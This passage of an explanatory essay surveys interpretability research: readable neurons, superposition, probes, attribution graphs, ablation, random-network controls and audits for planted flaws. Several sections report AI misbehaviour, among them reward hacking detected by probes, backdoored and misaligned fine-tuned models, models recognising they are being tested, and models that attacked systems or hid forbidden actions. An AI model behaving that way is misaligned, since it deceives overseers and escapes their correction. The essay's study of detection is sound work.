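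Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

This explanation needs careful testing, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Watching the steps occur in order during training is much better evidence than constructing the chain afterwards. Cammarata did this by retraining the original InceptionV1 architecture and following the least legible neurons, which spread to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones. Even if the explanation is right, predicting the neuron's behaviour still requires knowing about both "iy" and "do it yourself",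 though related concepts are easier to look for than random ones.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. The essay attributes the original result to weak tools and design problems in deep layers. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

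The famous neuron that responds to cats and cars may also have a simpler explanation. According to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article on the essay, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces and the fronts of some cars activate it, as do flames and jets of water from a fireboat, which a cat-and-car explanation would not cover. Round shapes such as wheels push its activation the other way. Researchers had misjudged such neurons partly because they relied on synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images.

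The best-known evidence for superposition in a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought later neurons would recover the car from this mixture. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit like it. Under the new interpretation, according to 高, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which may be dogs or cars.

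In a more direct test, also described by 高, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons stayed readable and became broader, and one combined the work of ten curve detectors for different angles. Under superposition, unrelated features should have ended up in the same neuron, so this counts against the idea that a network packs unrelated things together whenever it runs short of neurons. But curves are common in photographs, and sharing neurons helps most when features are rare, so the result may be weaker evidence of how a language model stores obscure facts.

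高 also reports that sparse autoencoder features were several times broader than the original neurons, whereas *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that they could be simpler. The two results may not conflict, since a decomposition can work well in one layer and badly in another, but they mean that an autoencoder's features are not necessarily cleaner than the neurons they replace.

### How many neurons a model needs

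Readable neurons are more useful if only a few matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

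But a small average rise in loss can hide large damage to a few tokens. If the original loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would add an average of 0.058 per token. Spread evenly, this would make each correct token about 6% less likely. The average would be the same if 99 of every 100 tokens were unaffected and the other became about 330 times less likely.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare group of activations for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

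AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom mentions the thing a given neuron responds to. In a harder test, using the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture more than a list of past examples.

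inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token still rose about twentyfold. The other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, showed the same pattern:

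| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figure of 320 neurons also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lets the model stay within the same loss budget with 12%. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.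 Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, whose router depends much less on the token it is handling.

Far fewer neurons can be enough for one narrow task. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. Their score for the remaining circuit C was

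faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron averaged out. If the whole model preferred "have" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the averaged-out model by 0, the score would be 0.95. About 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score, and removing them nearly abolished the preference. In another task, which required the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

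The circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse, partly because they measured the layer's output, which combines the contributions of many neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora works at the research organisation Transluce, and the study appeared before Cammarata's essay, so the argument for neurons does not rest on Goodfire's work alone.

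### What a neuron adds

A neuron can respond to several kinds of input and still do the same thing each time. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. A neuron contributes its activation a times a fixed vector w, so the stream r changes as follows:

r ← r + a·w

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, although an automated description of when it fires does not mention "John". The activations are negative, so the neuron adds the reverse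 of its vector, which a description of its positive activations would miss.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated texts. For example, a neuron can respond to texts about a password cracker and an evangelist because both are called John. Whether "John" counts as one concept or two depends on whether one is studying the neuron's effect on the next word or the subject of the text.

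Shone and Dunlap interpreted these contributions using the J-lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words by estimating how it would affect later outputs. The estimate averages over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they built a more reliable version of the J-lens. A tool of this kind could still miss a contribution that has no obvious counterpart in words.

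Superposition may also occur mainly outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in total, write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Another argument is that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components than there are neurons. If this is right, the neurons could be mostly readable even though the residual stream is compressed.

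### Which texts the evidence covers

A label based on one collection of texts may fail on another. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset, one of the findings that first turned researchers away from neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same concern about the Goodfire results. This research was originally meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and good predictions on familiar text are only weak evidence that it can.

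testingthewaters suggests trying the methods on random words, on prompts that contain a new pattern for the model to learn, on strange tokens known to disturb models, on system prompts, and on attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An explanation should also tell researchers more than they could learn by reading the prompt. These are proposals, not results, and the neurons might pass. But the corpus-beating texts of Tigges and colleagues only show that a description can find a neuron's strongest trigger. A neuron could still have an unknown second trigger in text that nobody thought to write.

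Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's claim uses "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The word can mean that a researcher can predict when a neuron fires, say what it adds to the stream, or explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The 2026 studies provide good evidence for the first two, at least for strong activations in the models they tested, but much less for the third. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% estimate, which so far comes only from Goodfire.

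### From readable neurons to a readable model

Even with perfect labels, there would be a great deal to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the loss budget. At ten seconds per label, a person would need 33 days without sleep to read the labels for one token. AI agents could read them much faster, but someone would still have to decide which details matter and check that the summary is faithful. The circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement is manageable because the question is narrow.

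Knowledge is also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until researchers change many of them. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can recognise what each one contributes. But a single relevant neuron does not necessarily store the fact, and leaving it out of an explanation might make no visible difference.

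The connections between readable parts can also be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. One can measure how strongly one component affects another through the residual stream by taking the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. In a crowded stream these vectors overlap even when the components are unrelated, just as the arrows at 120 degrees have a dot product of −0.5 whatever they stand for. The list of connections therefore contains strong links between components that are never active together. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for links that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had earlier observed that many links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Someone who read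 the weights like the lines of a program could not immediately tell these links from the ones that matter.

Components can also combine in ways that their separate labels do not predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. If a direction always stood for one concept, changing its strength should change only how much of that concept is present. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked well for one task produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors by training, and ordinary neurons may seldom behave this way. But the results show that the rest of the network can respond to a direction in a highly non-linear way, which a label for the direction would not reveal.

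Creel similarly argued that someone could check every step of a program and still not know how the steps work together. For large language models, researchers have recently made much more progress on the individual steps. Some practical uses require only an understanding of those steps. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task for which a few revealing neurons can be enough.

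## What interpretability tools reveal and where they mislead

Auditors look for hidden behaviours, but a doctor or loan officer usually wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers have several kinds of tool for explaining answers, and each can give a convincing but wrong result. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, probes test for a chosen concept in the activations, circuit tracing follows a computation step by step, and ablation switches off parts of the network.

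### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution takes a trained model and one input, and returns a number for each part of that input, such as a pixel or a word. For a picture, the numbers form a heat map called a saliency map. The simplest version uses a gradient, which here measures how much the model's score s for its answer would change if pixel xᵢ changed slightly:

importance of xᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

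A radiologist could use such a map to check whether a classifier responded to the lung or to a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

Attribution methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a model computes the score s = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The gradient gives x₁ an importance of 3 and x₂ an importance of 2. Setting either input to zero reduces the score from 6 to 0, so by that measure each input is responsible for the whole score. Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added, give each of them 3. The methods measure different things, and none of these results reveals that the model multiplies its inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) cites impossibility results showing that no attribution method meets a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

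A saliency map can also look right when the model has learned nothing useful. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran in 2018. They trained a digit classifier on random labels, so it did no better than guessing, and then generated saliency maps for a handwritten 0. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps, very similar to those for a properly trained model. They also compared maps before and after randomising a network's weights, and only two of the methods fully passed both checks. Some numerical measures detected differences that the eye missed. But people who use saliency maps mostly inspect them by eye, and a map that traces the outline of a 0 will seem reasonable to them.

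### Looking for a chosen concept

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They run labelled inputs through the network without changing it, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights v and a constant b so that

p = σ(v · h + b)

gives the probability that a concept is present, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy means that the layer holds the information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

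A probe can find information in a network's activations even if the network does not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists this among the field's obstacles, since probes detect correlations and not causes. It also mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A probe might detect fins accurately in such a model even if the model relied on the fingers. And if every fish in the photographs used to train a probe has fingers around it, a probe meant to detect fish may detect fingers instead.

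A correlation may be enough for monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can run in real time and detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. Such a monitor works only while the signal it detects accompanies cheating. New kinds of task or further training could break that link, so developers would have to keep checking it. Probes also cannot establish the title's claim that models know when they are cheating, because the signal could reflect the kind of situation in which cheating happens rather than any recognition of cheating.

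### Tracing one computation

Circuit tracing is meant to recover the steps a model takes between input and answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital.

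The researchers first trained a "replacement model", which uses 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the original model's neurons. For this prompt, they kept the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and added an error term wherever the imitation was inaccurate. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the final answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

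In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city. Together they lead to "Austin". Dallas also links directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked whether it also held for the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce.

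Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the intervention technique holds some activations at fixed values, which guarantees that certain effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

The tool's developers roughly judge that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The error terms have no interpretation. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why the model drew on one word and not another. A practised user can often spot the key steps in ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, which is quick for research but slow for checking a system that answers millions of questions a day.

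### Switching parts off

Ablation replaces the activation of one part of a model with another value and measures how the output changes over a set of inputs. Unlike a probe, it provides causal evidence, but the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose one neuron's activation a stays near 5 on every input, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 4), which is normally about 1. Setting a to its average of 5 changes almost nothing. Setting it to 0 turns the later neuron off and may ruin the model's answers, which would make the first neuron seem to carry vital information about the input when it carries almost none. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of verb agreement by using averages.

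An ablation that doesn't change a model's output can also mislead, because another part of the network may compensate for the part removed. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect. It fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a model usually keeps a fact until researchers change many neurons. Testing combinations of neurons soon becomes impractical, because 200 neurons form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three.

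### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

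Méloux and colleagues argue that AI interpretability has a similar problem. They cite work in which attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing that an explanation could describe.

A probe can succeed even when the network's weights are random. Suppose these weights turn the word "wonderful" into the activations (0.3, 0.5) and "terrible" into (−0.8, 0.4). A probe that only checks whether the first number is positive will separate the two words perfectly. The activations only preserve which word appeared, and the probe has learned from its labels which one is praise.

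Comparing the probe with guesswork would not reveal this. Imagine that a probe on a trained network classifies 800 of 1,000 film reviews correctly. Guessing would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 800 is 19 standard deviations better. Now train the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights, and suppose that four of them also get at least 800 right. Méloux and colleagues recommend the estimate

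p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many do at least as well as the trained one. Here p is 5/21, or 0.24. The score is almost impossible to reach by guessing, but it is quite ordinary for a random network. With 20 random networks, p falls below 0.05 only if none of them matches the trained one.

Real models can fail this test too. Méloux and colleagues trained probes for sentiment on every layer of BERT and on 100 randomised copies of it, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes scored well above chance on all of BERT's layers, but on none did they reliably score better than on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, they reliably scored better than on the copies only in BERT's middle layers. A score well above chance is therefore poor evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment. It may still have learned a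 good deal, since its later layers showed a growing advantage over the copies and the probes were given only an average over each sentence.

A control can also preserve part of what the model learned. Using Pythia-160m, a small language model, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%, and those after the trained layers clearly did better than that. Training had therefore added something in those layers, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. Many of these controls require no retraining and very little compute, even for large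 models.

### When several explanations fit

A real network can pass the random-network test and still leave researchers with several incompatible explanations. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if the evidence cannot single out one answer, however much of it they collect. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem, and give a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Three explanations of how the network gets from input to output fit its ordinary behaviour perfectly:

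| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A does the work" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "B does the work" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both contribute" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off part A alone, or part B alone, leaves the output unchanged. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are equally simple. But forcing each part to 1 while the input is 0 rules out every explanation except the one that includes both.

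If every candidate predicts the same behaviour, the choice between them is harmless until something inside the network changes. For example, if later fine-tuning left A stuck at 1, the output would always be 1, and an engineer who believed that B determined the output would not expect this.

In this toy network, it is obvious which interventions to try. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiment will expose them. Such redundancy is common. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they examined. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that survive testing, instead of whichever one the software happened to return. This matters even to researchers who believe there is a single true algorithm, because they cannot claim to have found it while another explanation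 fits equally well.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

To test their tools more fairly, researchers train a model to have a known flaw and ask auditors to find it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one such exercise in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

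Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models they tested had backdoors, meaning behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, and others had emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning. The comparison helped auditors find the trained behaviour from the weights, without guessing the right prompt. The same approach cast doubt on "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity material appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a tester who only asks the model questions could easily miss the difference.

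An audit by Lindsey and colleagues shows why it helps to combine tools. They studied a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for ordinary cooking topics such as herbs. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so anyone who relied on the graph alone might have dismissed features that affected the answer.

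*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both receive a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can contain the right information and still mislead a human reader. For this reason, the researchers checked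 their findings with independent methods.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, because the auditors know that there is something to look for. It is also much harder to learn anything from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and an audit catches 30% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

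0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.07

or 7%, hardly better than the 10% before. If the audit caught 95% of flaws, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the true catch rate for flaws that arise naturally. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method was quite likely to miss the computation that mattered for safety, and that a clean result should change people's minds only modestly.

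### Readable networks and chess lessons

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to understand. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small "weight-sparse" language models, in which almost all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one task, a model had to close a quotation in Python code with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detected that a quotation mark had appeared, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention step carried this information to the end of the text. On simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. However, a weight-sparse model needs far more computing power to reach the same ability. For now, such models are more useful for studying how circuits work than for replacing the models people use.

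Interpretability can also teach people something new. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, makes strong moves that experts find hard to explain. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched its activations for directions that corresponded to unfamiliar strategic ideas, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the test is demanding, because a plausible explanation unrelated to AlphaZero's play would not have helped the grandmasters choose its moves.

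### From full understanding to practical use

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He expected it within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Sharkey and colleagues had set a higher standard that January. They defined understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The obstacles they listed include the lack of a natural way to divide a network into parts, the weak theoretical basis of existing methods for dividing it, and the difficulty of checking whether a description of a part is correct.

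By the end of 2026, two of the leading teams had changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed partly because the need had become urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is harder to supervise them by reading what they write, and Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's research on models that recognise when they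 are being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complicated methods.

Full understanding may still be possible despite these changes. Amodei's longer forecast extends to between 2030 and 2035, and recent results on readable neurons suggest that dividing a network into parts may be easier than Sharkey and colleagues thought. The 2027 goal looks harder to meet because it requires reliable detection of naturally occurring flaws, and audits so far have mostly measured success on flaws planted deliberately.

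## How the opacity of a brain compares with that of an artificial network

Interpretability researchers cannot yet explain most of what a large model does, and neuroscientists are in much the same position with the brain, yet people rely on each other's judgement every day without looking inside anyone's head. However, an artificial network is far easier to experiment on than a brain.

### Recording, replaying, removing and copying

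Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation for any input, but no method comes close to this in an animal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. They use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow but is often too slow to show single spikes. Electrodes are fast enough but reach only a few thousand neurons. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and in tiny areas, while scanners that cover the whole brain cannot distinguish individual neurons.

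A network also gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, whereas a person's brain has changed by the time they see a picture again. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found large variation even in a worm a millimetre long. When they activated the same neuron repeatedly, other neurons responded only some of the time, and the response could even switch between excitation and inhibition. Neuroscientists therefore average over many trials, and the average may depend on what the subject is doing. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, describes a laboratory that recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they read sentences with and without grammatical errors. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of sentence,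 a signal called the P600, disappeared when the readers no longer had to answer questions about the text.

A researcher can ablate an artificial neuron and then restore it exactly, whereas damage to a brain is often permanent, and other regions may take over the lost function. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, is reversible, but the modification can have side effects. Randi and colleagues used worms that were less active than normal ones, and also had to immobilise them.

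A researcher can copy a network with one command, edit a thousand copies in different ways, and compare them. Nobody can copy a brain, and mapping its connections destroys it, because researchers have to fix the tissue with chemicals and cut it into extremely thin slices. The largest piece of human brain they have imaged in this detail measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes. A language model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, ten billion times less. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since raw images are much bulkier than the wiring diagram researchers extract from them. But a wiring diagram would still lack some of the information needed to run a brain, while the model's file contains everything needed to run the model.

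All these advantages depend on access to the network's weights. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may see only its inputs and outputs.

### A chip that researchers could record completely

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the idea that neuroscience mainly needs more data. They studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a stored number or sends a result elsewhere. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would lead to the textbook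 explanation of how the chip works.

In one experiment, the researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. For 1,565 transistors, removal made no difference, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that they were dedicated to the game that stopped.

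Other methods found real patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons seem to be "tuned" to brightness, but the examples that Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another method, meant to infer which regions influence each other, correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. In the game Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. A third method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell "well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding".

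Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. They also simulated only the start of each game, and removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. But they had complete data, so a lack of it cannot explain the failure. The result is also a warning for interpretability research, since ablation resembles removing transistors, and labelling a neuron by what activates it resembles measuring a transistor's response to brightness. Jonas and Kording could at least compare their findings with a textbook description of the chip, which nobody has for a language model.

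### A worm with a mapped nervous system

The worm that Randi and colleagues studied, *C. elegans*, is the usual biological example. Henry points out that researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the worm does and why. It crawls, searches for food, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm, but nobody can derive all these behaviors from the diagram.

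Randi and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the way signals travel. In 113 worms, they activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others, which covered 23,433 pairs, or 66% of those in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram and scored its predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

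This simulation scored below 0, where 1 is a perfect score, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Fitting the strength and sign of each wired connection to the measurements helped, but the agreement remained poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not wired to. In mutant worms that lack an important mechanism for this, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better.

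The worm is weaker evidence than the chip that access to a system's inner workings does not bring understanding. The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the next. Some of what remains unexplained about the worm may therefore be due to missing measurements. An artificial network's weights include both the strength and the sign of each connection.

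A simulation that behaves like an animal can also be a poor guide to how the animal works. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fruit fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs and the combination is biologically meaningless. The warning is timely because researchers now have much larger wiring diagrams to build on, such as Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, which covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly.

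### Short code, complicated results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, offer a reason why people can have complete access to a network and still not understand it. Like Duede and Davey, they start by contrasting transparent training code, which can be under 100 lines long for a network that recognises objects, with the opaque network it produces. They argue that people understand a system when they have a compact description of it, and that some trained networks may not have one.

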